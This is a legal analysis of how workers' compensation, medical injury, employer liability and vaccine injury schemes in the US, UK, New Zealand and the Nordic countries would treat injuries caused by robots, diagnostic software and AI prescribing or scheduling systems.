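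Most states make an exception for deliberate harm. Ohio presumes that an employer meant to injure a worker if it deliberately removed a safety guard. *Did Tweak to Safety Guard Leading to Finger Amputation Point to Tort* (2026) discusses whether adjusting a guard could count as removing it, in the case of a box factory worker who lost three fingers. An employer might similarly turn down a robot's sensitivity to people so that it stops less often. Ohio's Supreme Court has defined a guard as a device that shields the operator from a dangerous part of the equipment. Software that stops the robot does much the same job, but a judge could decide that a software setting is not a device.

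California also increases benefits by half when an employer commits "serious and willful misconduct". In *Paul Janikowski vs. Tesla Motors, Inc* (2025), the state's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board let such a finding against Tesla stand, although the company said it had safety protocols for the operation. When the employer is a company, a senior manager must have committed the misconduct. If a scheduling program assigned dangerous double shifts on its own, the increase would not apply unless such a manager knew and let it continue.

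### Employers that build their own robots

Workers can sue people or companies outside their employer, including the makers of the equipment that hurt them. *N.Y. Workers' Compensation Law Section 29* lets them take benefits and also sue over the "negligence or wrong of another not in the same employ". If the employer made the robot, there may be no one else to sue.

California allows a product claim against an employer only if the employer sold or otherwise transferred the product to an independent third party, which then provided it for the worker's use. A company that builds robots only for its own warehouses makes no such transfer. Amazon and Tesla develop robots that they use in their own buildings, so employees injured by those machines may be limited to workers' compensation benefits. South African law similarly protects a developer that owns its driverless taxis, but the warehouse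 worker at least receives benefits in return for losing the claim.

Whether an injured worker can sue can depend more on how a company divides up its business than on who designed the robot. In *Choate v. Landis Tool Co* (1980), a federal court in Michigan refused to dismiss a claim against a parent company that said it shared the immunity of its almost wholly owned subsidiary. On that approach, a worker could sue a robotics company that was in the same group as the employer but legally separate. If the group merged the two companies, the worker might lose the claim.

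Outside companies sometimes share the employer's protection from lawsuits. *Statutory Employment Status Sinks La. Plant Workers’ Tort Claim for Smashed-Hand Injury* (2026) reports that a man whose hand was crushed by a 2,500-pound valve could not sue the owner of the Louisiana plant, because state law treated the owner as his employer. In *Auger v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc* (2002), a temporary worker appealed a trial court's decision that ABB, which makes industrial robots, was his "co-employer" and therefore immune.

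These cases suggest that robot makers could obtain immunity by supplying both the robots and the people working beside them, then claiming to be those workers' employer. In *10 Areas of Employment and Labor Law Most Impacted by Robotics*, Mathiason wondered whether robot makers might seek this immunity through legislation.

### When the robot learned the dangerous behaviour

The cause of a robot's movement is irrelevant to an employee's claim for workers' compensation, even if the robot learned to move unsafely near people, but it matters a great deal in a lawsuit against the robot's maker.

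If a brake fails because somebody assembled it badly, an engineer can compare it with the drawings and show the difference. But a robot that has learned to take corners too fast may have no broken part, and every copy of its software may be identical. The worker then has to argue that the design was unsafe, for example because the maker should have fitted a sensor that stops the wheels regardless of the software.

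*Holbrook* is encouraging here because the claim against the line's builder survived even though the robot did exactly what its programming required. Shortly after the worker's death, somebody reprogrammed the line so that opening any door would shut down all the robots. Such a change can help show that a safer design was possible, although American courts restrict its use as proof of a defect. But that robot followed instructions a person had written, whereas if a learning robot takes a corner too fast, nobody may be able to say which training data caused it.

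If a robot goes on learning in the warehouse, its behaviour may have changed by the time an engineer examines it, so a claim against the maker could depend on whether anybody kept a copy of the software from the day of the accident. The maker will argue that the robot learned its behaviour from the employer's layout and targets. In many states a jury can assign part of the blame to the employer, even though the worker cannot sue it, and this reduces what the maker has to pay.

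The employer or its insurer can recover from the maker, usually by taking a share of what the worker wins. In August 2026 Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that an employer can reclaim benefits that duplicate the worker's damages, minus its share of the legal costs (*Ky. Supreme Court Rejects Fee-First Rule in Employer Subrogation Case* (2026)). For example, a worker might receive $60,000 in benefits, then spend $100,000 suing a robot maker and win $300,000, including $60,000 for the same bills and wages. The legal costs took a third of the award, so the employer gives up a third of its $60,000 and gets back $40,000.

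Like motor insurers, workers' compensation insurers must prove that the maker was liable to recover what they paid, so recovery is realistic only for the few very serious injuries. Employers pay for the rest through their premiums.

### Britain's 1969 Act

British employees can sue their employers, and the *Employers’ Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969* requires employers to insure against such claims. But that insurance pays only if the employer is liable, which normally means the employer was negligent.

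In 1959 the House of Lords decided in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* that a careful employer was not liable for a hidden defect in a tool from a reputable supplier. The tool had splintered and cost a worker the sight of one eye. Parliament reversed the result with the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*. If an employee is injured at work by a defect in equipment the employer provided, and the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the Act deems the employer negligent too. The employer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, but it cannot contract out of the rule.

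The warehouse robot is plainly equipment, which the Act defines to include "any plant and machinery", and the software that controls it should count as part of the machine. It is less certain whether software on its own is equipment. The definition is open-ended, and the House of Lords read it broadly in *Knowles v Liverpool City Council* (1993), where a paving slab that a worker was laying counted as equipment. Including a rota program that runs on another company's servers would require an even broader reading, because the employer provides access to a service rather than an object. If a court accepted the program as equipment, the Act could also cover stress, because it defines personal injury to include any impairment of a person's mental condition.

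The Act helps when a robot has a long software supply chain, because it covers the fault of a third party "whether identified or not". The worker must prove that a third party was careless, but not whether it was the model's developer, the sensor supplier or the company that installed the robot. The Act covers only people with a contract of employment or apprenticeship, which excludes most couriers who work through apps.

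The table applies the American and British rules to different causes of the warehouse accident, assuming that an outside company made the robot.

| What went wrong | American workers' compensation | American suit against the maker | British claim against the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker assembled a brake badly | Pays | Should succeed | Succeeds under the 1969 Act |
| The maker trained the software carelessly | Pays | Succeeds if the worker can prove a defect or negligence | Succeeds if the worker can prove the carelessness |
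| The employer turned off the robot's detection of people | Pays | Probably fails | Succeeds, because the employer was negligent |
| The robot learned a dangerous habit although everyone took care | Pays | Succeeds only if the design counts as defective | Probably fails |

Workers in the last row have one more argument in Britain. The Act defines fault as negligence, breach of statutory duty or any "other act or omission which gives rise to liability in tort". A maker can be strictly liable for a defective product, so a worker could argue that supplying the robot was such an act. If a court agreed, the Act would cover some defects that were nobody's fault in the ordinary sense. The argument fits the Act's wording, but Parliament passed the Act 18 years before Britain introduced strict product liability.

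Under older rules, injured employees could sometimes win a claim without proving negligence. In *Stark v Post Office* (2000), a postman was thrown from his bicycle when part of a brake broke. Nobody could have discovered the flaw, but the Court of Appeal held the employer liable because safety regulations required work equipment to be in good repair. Since October 2013, employees have generally been unable to sue for breach of those regulations unless they can show negligence.

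The warehouse worker would probably be left with Industrial Injuries Disablement Benefit, a weekly state payment that does not depend on fault. It normally requires a disability assessed at 14% or more, and the amount depends on the degree of disability, not on previous earnings.

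## Does a medical injury scheme pay when the software made the mistake?

In the third test case, a hospital program marks a scan showing a tumour as clear, no clinician looks at it, and the patient learns of the cancer a year later. New Zealand and the Nordic countries compensate medical injuries without proof of negligence, and their schemes would probably pay this patient. In the United States and England, the patient would normally have to show that the hospital was legally liable. The funds that cover American and English hospitals do not usually cover the company that made the program.

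Although the New Zealand and Nordic schemes are called "no-fault", they usually pay for a missed diagnosis only if a competent professional would have found the illness in time. This test suits software that misses what a professional would have caught, but it is harder to apply once software finds illnesses that people miss.

### New Zealand: treatment by a registered professional

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which also pays New Zealand's road victims, covers medical harm under separate rules. Under New Zealand's *Accident Compensation Act 2001*, a "treatment injury" has to meet three conditions:

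- the patient was seeking treatment from a registered health professional, or receiving it from one or at one's direction
- the treatment caused the injury
- the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment

Software cannot be a registered health professional because the *Accident Compensation (Definitions) Regulations 2019* limit the term to "a person" in one of 26 occupations, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and, since December 2024, paramedics. But the mistake does not have to be the professional's. In the test case, a doctor presumably ordered the scan and a radiographer took it, and both occupations are on the list.

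The Act also defines treatment broadly. It includes diagnosing a condition, failing to treat it in time, and the failure of any equipment, device or tool used in treatment. It also covers a hospital's "support systems", such as policies and administrative processes, if they directly support treatment. The hospital's practice of sending only flagged scans to a radiologist looks like one of these, so the patient could base a claim on it without proving that the program malfunctioned.

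The Act excludes harm "solely attributable to a resource allocation decision", so ACC might argue that the hospital adopted this practice to save radiologists' time. That defence should fail because the program's mistake also contributed to the harm. ACC could also hardly call the missed tumour an ordinary consequence of being scanned. According to Community Law's *Injuries caused by medical treatment*, a guide for the public, an ordinary consequence is one that is more likely than not to happen, and a program that missed most tumours would not be in use.

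### Is a growing tumour an injury?

The scheme does not normally cover disease, but it makes an exception for disease that is a treatment injury. In *Accident Compensation Corporation v AZ* (2023), New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered the case of a woman born with spina bifida. A health professional had misread her mother's 20-week scan, and the mother would have ended the pregnancy if she had known. The court held that the daughter had cover for her condition, upholding the decision of a High Court judge who had compared the continued development of her spina bifida to an undetected tumour. The Court of Appeal also said that doubtful cases should lean towards cover unless the Act plainly excludes them.

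The patient must still show that the lost year made a difference. *Treatment injury* (Speight, 2024), a chapter of a legal handbook, lists failed claims in which earlier treatment would not have changed the outcome, and one in which the patient had lost only a chance of recovery. If the cancer spread to the liver during that year, the spread itself can be the injury, but the claim is much weaker if the delay only cut the chance of survival from 60% to 50%. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported the case of a man with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, who was admitted to hospital seven or eight hours late. The experts agreed that early treatment was desirable, but his family lost in three courts because they could not prove what the delay had done.

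Software does not make this part of the claim any harder, because a doctor can compare the two scans without anyone examining the program's code. ACC investigates at its own expense and has two months to decide a treatment claim. It can extend that to four months, or to nine if the claimant agrees.

### A program that worked as designed

ACC does not accept every missed diagnosis as a treatment injury. Its guide for the clinicians who advise it (ACC, 2020) requires a departure from clinical standards. Another treatment must have been available, and the professional "could and should" have given it based on the signs visible at the time. The Court of Appeal considered the same question in *Adlam v Accident Compensation Corporation* (2017), which concerned a caesarean section that doctors might have performed earlier.

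The patient in the test case can meet this standard because the tumour is visible on the scan, so a radiologist who looked would have acted. A patient whose tumour was too faint for any radiologist to see would have more trouble. Even if the program usually catches such tumours, missing this one breaks no human standard. The program may not have failed as equipment either, since its makers never promised it would catch every tumour.

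A 2025 District Court ruling would help the second patient. According to RNZ's *ACC appealing court decision ordering it to fund care of baby* (2025), a screening test put a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down syndrome at about one in 13,000. She relied on the result, declined further tests, and had a baby with the condition. She did not argue that anyone had carried out the test incorrectly, but Judge Allison Sinclair granted cover because the result was wrong and the woman had relied on it. ACC got permission to appeal to the High Court, arguing that something must have indicated at the time that she needed the further tests.

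The case did not involve AI, but a screening test with a known error rate is more like a diagnostic program than a careless radiologist is. If Sinclair's reasoning survives, a patient who relies on a program's false all-clear would not have to show that a person would have done better. If ACC's reasoning prevails, New Zealand would cover only software mistakes that a competent person would have avoided.

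### When no health professional was involved

Suppose someone photographs a mole with a phone app, the app classifies it as harmless, and it turns out to be a melanoma. ACC would refuse the claim. No registered professional was involved, so this is not a treatment injury, and a growing cancer is not an accident. The patient could then sue the app's developer. Such lawsuits are unusual in New Zealand, but the bar on them applies only to injuries that the scheme covers.

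The result would probably change if a medical practice ran the app. The Act covers people "seeking treatment" from a professional as well as those receiving it, so a patient wrongly sent home by the practice's chatbot should qualify.

A patient harmed by the wrong medicine might have fewer conditions to meet if an AI service supplied it than if a doctor chose it. Under the Act, swallowing a solid or liquid on a specific occasion is an accident unless it was treatment by a registered professional or at one's direction. If no professional was involved, a sudden reaction to a dangerous tablet might therefore count as an ordinary accident. Damage that built up over months would probably fall outside the scheme as a gradual process. In practice a pharmacist would usually dispense the tablets, so a registered professional would be involved. Even then cover isn't certain, since Speight's list of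 failed claims includes one from 2012 over the wrong kind of medication.

### ACC's 2026 statement on AI

ACC's *Working with AI in healthcare* (March 2026) says health providers who treat its claimants should check what AI tools produce and make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment themselves. ACC's *FAQs for Working with AI in healthcare* says providers must verify AI outputs "at all times" and that accountability does not pass to the developer, the vendor or ACC. But it also lists tools that sort test results and flag abnormal ones as a common use of AI, and such a tool saves little time if somebody has to check every result it didn't flag.

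The hospital in the test case plainly ignored this guidance. The patient would not lose cover as a result, because cover depends on the Act, and the failure might help to show that the hospital departed from proper standards. But holding the hospital accountable would have limited financial effect, because the patient cannot sue it for a covered injury. The main consequences would be a complaint to the Health and Disability Commissioner or professional discipline.

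The statement does not apply to developers, and ACC does not approve AI tools. Workers' levies and general taxation pay for treatment injuries, so a foreign company whose program missed the tumour would contribute nothing.

### Sweden, Denmark and Finland: could an experienced specialist have avoided it?

The Nordic schemes pay for injuries that better care would have avoided. Sweden's *Patient Injuries Act* (1996) lists six kinds of injury, three of which matter here. One is harm that a different procedure, or the same procedure done differently, would have prevented. Another is an incorrect diagnosis. Assessors judge both by the standard of "an experienced specialist or other experienced professional in the field". The third is harm from the failure or incorrect handling of a medical device, for which the Act sets no specialist standard.

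The patient must show that one of these probably caused the injury. The English translation published by Löf, the insurer of Sweden's public health care, uses the phrase "overwhelming probability", but the Swedish phrase normally means more likely than not.

This standard is hypothetical, so it doesn't matter that no human specialist was involved in the real events. A radiologist looks at the old scan and gives an opinion on whether an experienced colleague would have seen the tumour. In the test case the answer is yes, and the patient gets paid. Assessors don't have to decide whether the program was defective or why it marked the scan as clear.

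Health workers must still be involved somewhere, because the Act defines health care as activities carried out by personnel covered by Swedish patient safety law. A hospital that takes scans and uses software to read them should qualify, but the phone app probably would not.

Denmark uses a similar standard, which replaced the ordinary negligence rule (Luk 2012, *The basis of liability in section 20, subsection 1, No. 1-4*). Patienterstatningen, the patient compensation body, describes it in the leaflet *Har du fået det værre af behandling eller medicin* as a comparison with "the most experienced specialist" in the field. It also describes a reasonableness rule for injuries that happened without anyone making a mistake, but Danish law generally doesn't apply that rule to a missed diagnosis.

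Delayed diagnosis is a common reason for payment. Hirvensalo, Rämö and colleagues (2026) counted 2,550 such cases over six years in *Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of compensated patient injuries in Finland*. But in Sweden, barely half of the 9,000 to 10,000 cases of all kinds each year led to compensation, according to Johansson (2010) in *The Swedish system for compensation of patient injuries*.

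### Who is the specialist when software reads the scan?

The standard causes trouble when software and specialists miss different things. The table assumes that the delay let the cancer spread.

| What happened | Sweden | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| A program missed a tumour that an experienced radiologist would have seen | Pays | Pays |
| A program missed a tumour too faint for any radiologist | Pays only if the miss counts as a device failure | Refuses on ACC's view, may pay on Judge Sinclair's |
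| A radiologist working alone missed a faint tumour that a program would have caught | Pays only if experienced specialists would have used the program | Probably the same |
| A phone app missed a melanoma and the patient saw no professional | Probably refuses | Refuses, but the patient can sue |

In *Patientskadeersättning i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder*, a Lund University law thesis on AI-read mammograms, Sitell (2025) concludes that patients will struggle to prove that an opaque program was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Sitell suggests a special presumption in the patient's favour and a power for courts to order manufacturers to hand over logs and technical documents. These proposals would mostly help the patient in the second row, because the patient in the first row can rely on the incorrect diagnosis without showing that the device was defective.

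Sitell also wants to revise the "experienced specialist" standard, because software now reads mammograms too. The new standard could be a specialist who uses the software that good hospitals normally use. This would keep the standard in line with practice, but it would not help the patient in the second row, whose tumour that specialist would also have missed. Comparing the program with the best software on the market would help more patients, but the insurer would have to run old scans through rival programs, and one of them would often have caught the tumour by luck.

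### Does better software make human mistakes avoidable?

The third row of the table could become the most expensive. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in which an AI diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through the same simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

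These figures don't show that half of all human misdiagnoses are now avoidable in the legal sense. The physicians were generalists, while the Nordic standard refers to specialists, who would presumably do better in their own fields. The program must also have been available at the time of treatment. Region Nordjylland, a Danish regional health authority, explains in a legal note that assessors must use the knowledge available at that time and ignore later methods.

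Once good hospitals use such a system routinely, an experienced specialist would consult it, and a doctor who didn't would fall below the standard. More patients would then qualify for compensation, even though doctors had become no worse. Sweden might reach that point sooner, because its Act lets assessors consider in hindsight whether "another available procedure" would have been less risky. A patient could argue that a program already installed in the hospital was such a procedure, although assessors might still treat the case as an ordinary misdiagnosis.

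### One faulty program and thousands of patients

Sweden's patient insurance pays at most 1,000 times a price-linked base amount for a single event, or about 59 million kronor in 2026. Each patient can receive up to 200 base amounts, so five people with the most serious injuries would use up the whole sum. If more people are injured that seriously, the Act reduces everyone's payment in proportion.

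Parliament probably had a fire or a contaminated drug in mind. If a program misread the same kind of tumour in 3,000 women and the faulty software counted as one event, the claims could easily exceed the limit. If each misread scan counted separately, the limit would hardly matter. Counting each scan separately seems better, since each woman had her own examination on her own day, but insurers would have a strong reason to argue for a single event.

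In Sweden, an insurer that pays a patient takes over any claim the patient had under the Product Liability Act, so it can recover money from the maker. The patient may instead skip the scheme and sue.

### American funds for enrolled doctors and hospitals

According to the Niskanen Center's *Medical injury?*, American patients must show negligence to win a malpractice claim. Some states have patient compensation funds, but these exist mainly to limit what doctors and hospitals pay, and patients must still prove fault.

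In Indiana, for example, a doctor or hospital joins the fund by proving it has insurance and paying a surcharge. If a patient wins a malpractice claim, the provider or its insurer pays the first $500,000 and the fund pays the rest, up to a total of $1.8 million. The fund would pay the patient in the test case only if the hospital was liable, for instance because it was careless not to have anyone check the unflagged scans.

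A software developer cannot normally join Indiana's fund. The state defines a health care provider as a person or company "licensed or legally authorized" by the state to work as a physician, hospital, nurse and so on, and the definition does not include selling software to hospitals. This can help a badly injured patient, because the $1.8 million limit applies only to providers who have joined. A patient who proved that the program was defective could recover more from its maker than from the hospital. But if the maker is a small company with little insurance, the fund will not cover what the maker cannot pay.

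Florida and Virginia also have birth injury funds, which are much closer to real no-fault schemes. Suppose a program that monitors a baby's heartbeat during labour fails to raise the alarm, and lack of oxygen damages the baby's brain. Florida's fund covers severe and permanent injuries of this kind whether a doctor, a nurse or a machine missed the warning signs, but only if a participating physician took part in the birth.

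Participating physicians in Florida pay $5,000 a year and hospitals pay $50 for each live birth, but the developer of the monitoring program pays nothing. The family gives up the right to sue those directly involved in the birth, with narrow exceptions. A company that only supplied software probably wasn't directly involved, so the family may still be able to sue it.

### The British health service's negligence cover

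In England, NHS Resolution runs the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, which pays claims against member hospital trusts. The scheme pays only what a member legally owes. If courts accept the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a trust cannot escape a claim by blaming a developer, the trust would owe the patient in the test case compensation, and the scheme would pay it. If they don't, the patient would have to show that someone at the trust was careless, or sue the developer.

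The developer needs its own insurance, because supplying software does not make it a member of the scheme. A company that provided a scan-reading service to NHS patients might be able to join, because the scheme has been open to private providers of NHS care since 2013. *Law on AI must be changed to protect injured people* (2026), from APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, says the law is lagging behind and calls for changes so that patients injured by faulty AI can pursue compensation. APIL's members earn their living from such claims, but the law is uncertain.

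### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than most places in letting software act without a doctor. One pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Another, which began in October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

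A patient's legal position therefore depends partly on when they joined. If the 90th patient has a bad reaction, a court can judge the care of the physician who approved the prescription. The 400th patient can blame a physician only for what happened after the review. The 5,000th may have no one to blame unless the company was careless in designing or supervising the system.

Utah has no patient compensation fund, so injured patients have to rely on private insurance. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy covering its AI system, which would hold the system to the same responsibility as a doctor. But an agreement between a company and its insurer can't change what a patient has to prove in court. Suppose the system renews a blood pressure tablet for a man whose kidneys have begun to fail. The policy would help him if Doctronic accepted that its software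 should have done what a careful doctor would have done. If Doctronic contested the claim, he would need a judge to apply a doctor's standard of care to a program.

Utah could solve this by making the company liable, as a condition of each pilot, whenever its system makes a decision that would be malpractice if a doctor had made it. This deeming rule, like those that treat a company as the driver of its driverless car, would give the insurer a definite risk to price, and patients would not have to wait for the courts.

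### The argument that AI strengthens the case for no-fault schemes

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI gives countries with negligence-based systems a new reason to abandon them. Hospitals will adopt a program once it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, even if it still makes some. Doctors who know that it outperforms them will tend to follow its advice even when it is wrong, and doing so will usually not be negligent.

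In one example, a program gives a junior doctor in a busy emergency department a 76% chance that a patient with chest pain has condition A. She treats him for A, which fits his symptoms, but he has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. She may have been unable to tell, and overruling the program may have felt like overruling a senior colleague. Such programs could reduce the number of injured patients but also make each injured patient less likely to receive compensation.

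The paper then considers ways to repair negligence law and finds each unsatisfactory. Blaming the doctor for every bad recommendation is unfair, because nobody could spot all the program's errors. Product liability works for a program that systematically misreads certain patients, but not for scattered mistakes. If two programs each identify 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer, they will probably miss different patients, so one program catching a case does not make the other defective. Treating software as a legal person would leave courts to decide what it means for a mathematical model to be careless.

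Under one proposed no-fault scheme, compensation would depend only on whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful. The state and developers could finance a fund, which would take over patients' legal claims and recover money from developers when a design or manufacturing failure caused the harm.

The paper's criticism of negligence law is persuasive, but no existing scheme is as simple as the remedy it proposes. The paper says that New Zealand's patients need not show a causal link between the action and the harm, but the Act requires treatment to have caused the injury. The Nordic schemes, and New Zealand's in ACC's view, also compare a missed diagnosis with what a competent professional would have done. A country that copied one of these schemes would still refuse compensation to some of the patients Holm and colleagues want to help, including the one whose tumour only software could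 have seen.

They also limit their argument to software that advises a professional. The program in the test case decides by itself which scans anybody sees, and the Utah systems can prescribe, so their argument about doctors who reasonably follow advice doesn't apply to either. The hospital or company that put the program in charge is a more obvious defendant than the junior doctor, so negligence law may work better in some of these cases, though not if the hospital chose and supervised the program carefully.

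Governments usually reject no-fault schemes because of their cost, as Holm and colleagues acknowledge. These schemes could be expensive even if software made care safer. Suppose doctors seriously injure 100 patients a year and 30 of those patients win compensation. If software cut the injuries to 60 and a no-fault scheme paid all 60, the number of payments would double even though fewer patients were hurt. The scheme would spend less on lawyers and could pay smaller sums, but it would still need funding.

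Critics also say that no-fault schemes weaken the incentive to be careful. New Zealand relies partly on complaints and discipline, and ACC must notify the responsible authority when it believes the public is at risk. This could work well for software, because a national scheme that receives every claim may notice that the same program caused mistakes in ten hospitals, a pattern that separate confidential settlements would hide. However, finding the pattern would not make a foreign developer pay for the harm.

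In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie supports a similar fund for nearly the opposite reason. Sie thinks lawsuits exist to redress wrongs, so patients whom nobody wronged should not be able to sue, and courts should not stretch the law to help them. The fund would be modelled on the American vaccine injury programme, and Sie does not want fear of liability to deter companies from developing medical AI. Holm and colleagues would let their fund pursue those companies so that the companies fix their errors.

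A fund for AI injuries alone would also need a rule for deciding which injuries AI caused. If a radiologist glanced at a scan after a program had wrongly marked it clear, both the patient and the radiologist would want to blame the program. Holm and colleagues hope that an AI fund would gradually lead to a scheme for all medical injuries. Until then, patients would receive compensation if a program misread their scan but not if a blameless radiologist did.

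## Does vaccine injury compensation pay when AI designed, chose or scheduled the vaccine?

If the clinic in the fourth test case were in the United States, the family could probably claim for the harm the live vaccine did to their child, because eligibility under the federal vaccine programme does not depend on who or what put the child on the list. The programme would also cover reactions to a vaccine designed by an AI system, provided it was a type of vaccine the programme covers. But if the software had wrongly left a healthy child off the list and the child had caught measles, the programme would pay nothing.

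### How an American claim works

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the programme covers 16 vaccines. Most are childhood vaccines, but adults who receive them can claim too. The claimant files a petition against the health secretary, and one of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides it.

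The Vaccine Injury Table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must begin. Elliott and Fink's *'No-Fault' Federal Liability Coverage for Health Care Providers* gives the example of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, which must begin within four hours of a chickenpox vaccination. If the injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves that something unrelated did.

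Claimants whose injury is not listed on the table, or began too late, have to prove causation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), they need a plausible medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and symptoms that began at a time that fits the theory. They still don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

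An award covers medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The programme also pays the claimant's lawyer, usually even if the claim fails, and the lawyer cannot charge the client anything more.

People with a covered injury must petition the programme before they can sue the vaccine's manufacturer, or whoever gave the injection, for more than $1,000. If they accept the programme's decision, they can no longer sue either. They can sue if they reject it, or if they withdraw because the special master has not decided within 240 days. Even then, they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine, because the Supreme Court ruled out all such claims in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (Congressional Research Service, 2011).

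The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25.

### The programme's record

People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health department agency that helps run the programme. The programme had compensated 13,310 of them and dismissed 13,360. It had paid out about $5.6 billion, roughly $5 billion to claimants and the rest to lawyers.

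The programme is now less harsh than the even split suggests. Thousands of the dismissed petitions blamed vaccines for autism, a theory that special masters rejected in test cases and that research does not support. Among decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 74% succeeded, and there were about two awards for every million doses distributed. About 60% of awards are settlements, in which the government pays without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury.

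In the 2025 financial year the programme paid claimants $143 million, an average of about $138,000 per award, and paid lawyers another $64 million. Its trust fund held more than $4 billion by the early 2020s, since the tax had usually raised more than the programme spent.

Claims take two to three years on average, according to HRSA, although Congress meant special masters to decide within 240 days. More than 3,400 petitions were pending at the end of September 2025, or over 400 for each special master. Congress capped the number of special masters at eight, and annual filings have risen 62% in ten years.

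### A vaccine designed by AI

Under the U.S. Code's *Petitions for compensation* section, a petition must show that the injured person received a listed vaccine and suffered either an injury on the Vaccine Injury Table within the table's time limit or another injury that the vaccine caused. The effects must have lasted more than six months, unless the person died or needed both a hospital stay and surgery. None of these requirements depends on anyone's conduct, so it makes no difference whether a chemist or a neural network designed the vaccine.

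The table also lists vaccines by type, not by brand or method of design. If an AI system designed a new seasonal flu vaccine, the programme should cover it as soon as doctors began using it. Coverage would take longer for a vaccine against a disease not yet on the table, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would have to recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women, the health secretary would have to add it to the table, and Congress would have to tax it. A cancer vaccine that software tailors to one adult's tumour would probably never qualify.

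The presumption of causation may be less useful for new designs, because the table reflects experience with older vaccines. Suppose the AI-designed flu vaccine damages the kidneys, which no flu vaccine is known to do. The claimant would have to prove causation without any published research on that reaction. The claimant would only have to explain what the vaccine's protein did in the body, so it would not matter if nobody could explain why the software chose it. If the secretary later added the injury to the table, people harmed up to eight years earlier would have two years to claim.

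### The wrong child, dose or date

*Immunizing the Immunizers* (2022) divides vaccine injuries into reactions to the ingredients and harm from human error in giving the injection. The programme covers some injuries caused by human error. Its injury table has included shoulder injuries since 2017, and these often happen because someone used the wrong size of needle or inserted it in the wrong place, according to *Sticking Points*, a guide for Colorado lawyers.

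The health department published a rule removing shoulder injuries in January 2021, arguing that Congress had meant to cover harm from vaccines, not from poor technique. The next administration withdrew the rule. Even if that argument were revived and succeeded, it should not hurt the family's claim in the test case, because the vaccine's live virus caused the illness, even though the software chose the child by mistake.

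If the vaccine was for measles, the family has an even stronger claim, because the table lists measles caused by the vaccine strain in a person with a weakened immune system. The illness must appear within 12 months of vaccination, but that limit does not apply if a laboratory identifies the vaccine strain. The family would not have to show that the nurse, the clinic or the software company did anything wrong.

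The six-month rule is a bigger obstacle. A child who spent three weeks in hospital, needed no surgery and recovered fully within six months would get nothing from the programme. Only people who qualify to file a petition must do so before suing, so this family could probably sue the clinic immediately, but would have to prove negligence.

Other scheduling mistakes have different results:

| What the software did | Does the programme pay? |
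|---|---|
| Sent the wrong child for a listed vaccine, which caused a lasting injury | Yes, as if it were the right child |
| Ordered a double dose, which caused a lasting injury | Yes, but the family may have to prove causation |
| Scheduled a dose too early to work, and the child later caught the disease | Probably not, because the vaccine did not cause the disease |
| Left a child off the list, and the child caught the disease | No, because the child received no vaccine |
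| Sent a child with a weakened immune system for a yellow fever vaccine | No, because that vaccine is not listed |

Leaving people off the list may be the commonest of these mistakes, and the programme was never meant to deal with it.

Two injections at the same appointment can also fall under different rules. Ruble, a pharmacy professor, discusses a patient who received a Tdap booster, which the programme covers, and a type of pneumococcal vaccine that it doesn't cover. The patient sued the pharmacy over the pneumococcal injection. If the Tdap booster had caused the injury, the programme would have protected the pharmacy from the lawsuit.

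### Is the software company a manufacturer or an administrator?

The company that sold the clinic its scheduling software is probably neither a manufacturer nor an administrator of the vaccine, so the family could sue it without petitioning first. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, a manufacturer is an organisation that "manufactures, imports, processes, or distributes under its label" a listed vaccine. The Act doesn't define a vaccine administrator, but its closest defined term, "health care provider", means a licensed professional or organisation under whose authority someone gives the vaccine.

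This could change if the software had more authority. If a state went further than Utah's prescribing pilots and licensed a company's AI system to order vaccinations, the company could argue that nurses gave the vaccines under the company's authority. A hospital or pharmacy chain that wrote its own scheduling program would already have protection, because it gives the injections.

The closest precedent concerns thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. In *Moss v. Merck & Company* (Smith, 2004), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue its maker, Eli Lilly, over their daughter's autism, without deciding whether thimerosal had harmed her. The judges held that Eli Lilly was not a vaccine manufacturer, because a preservative is no more a vaccine than a piston is an engine.

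Congress had briefly taken the opposite view. A 2002 law extended the protection to makers of vaccine components, reportedly to benefit Eli Lilly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Congress repealed those provisions three months later.

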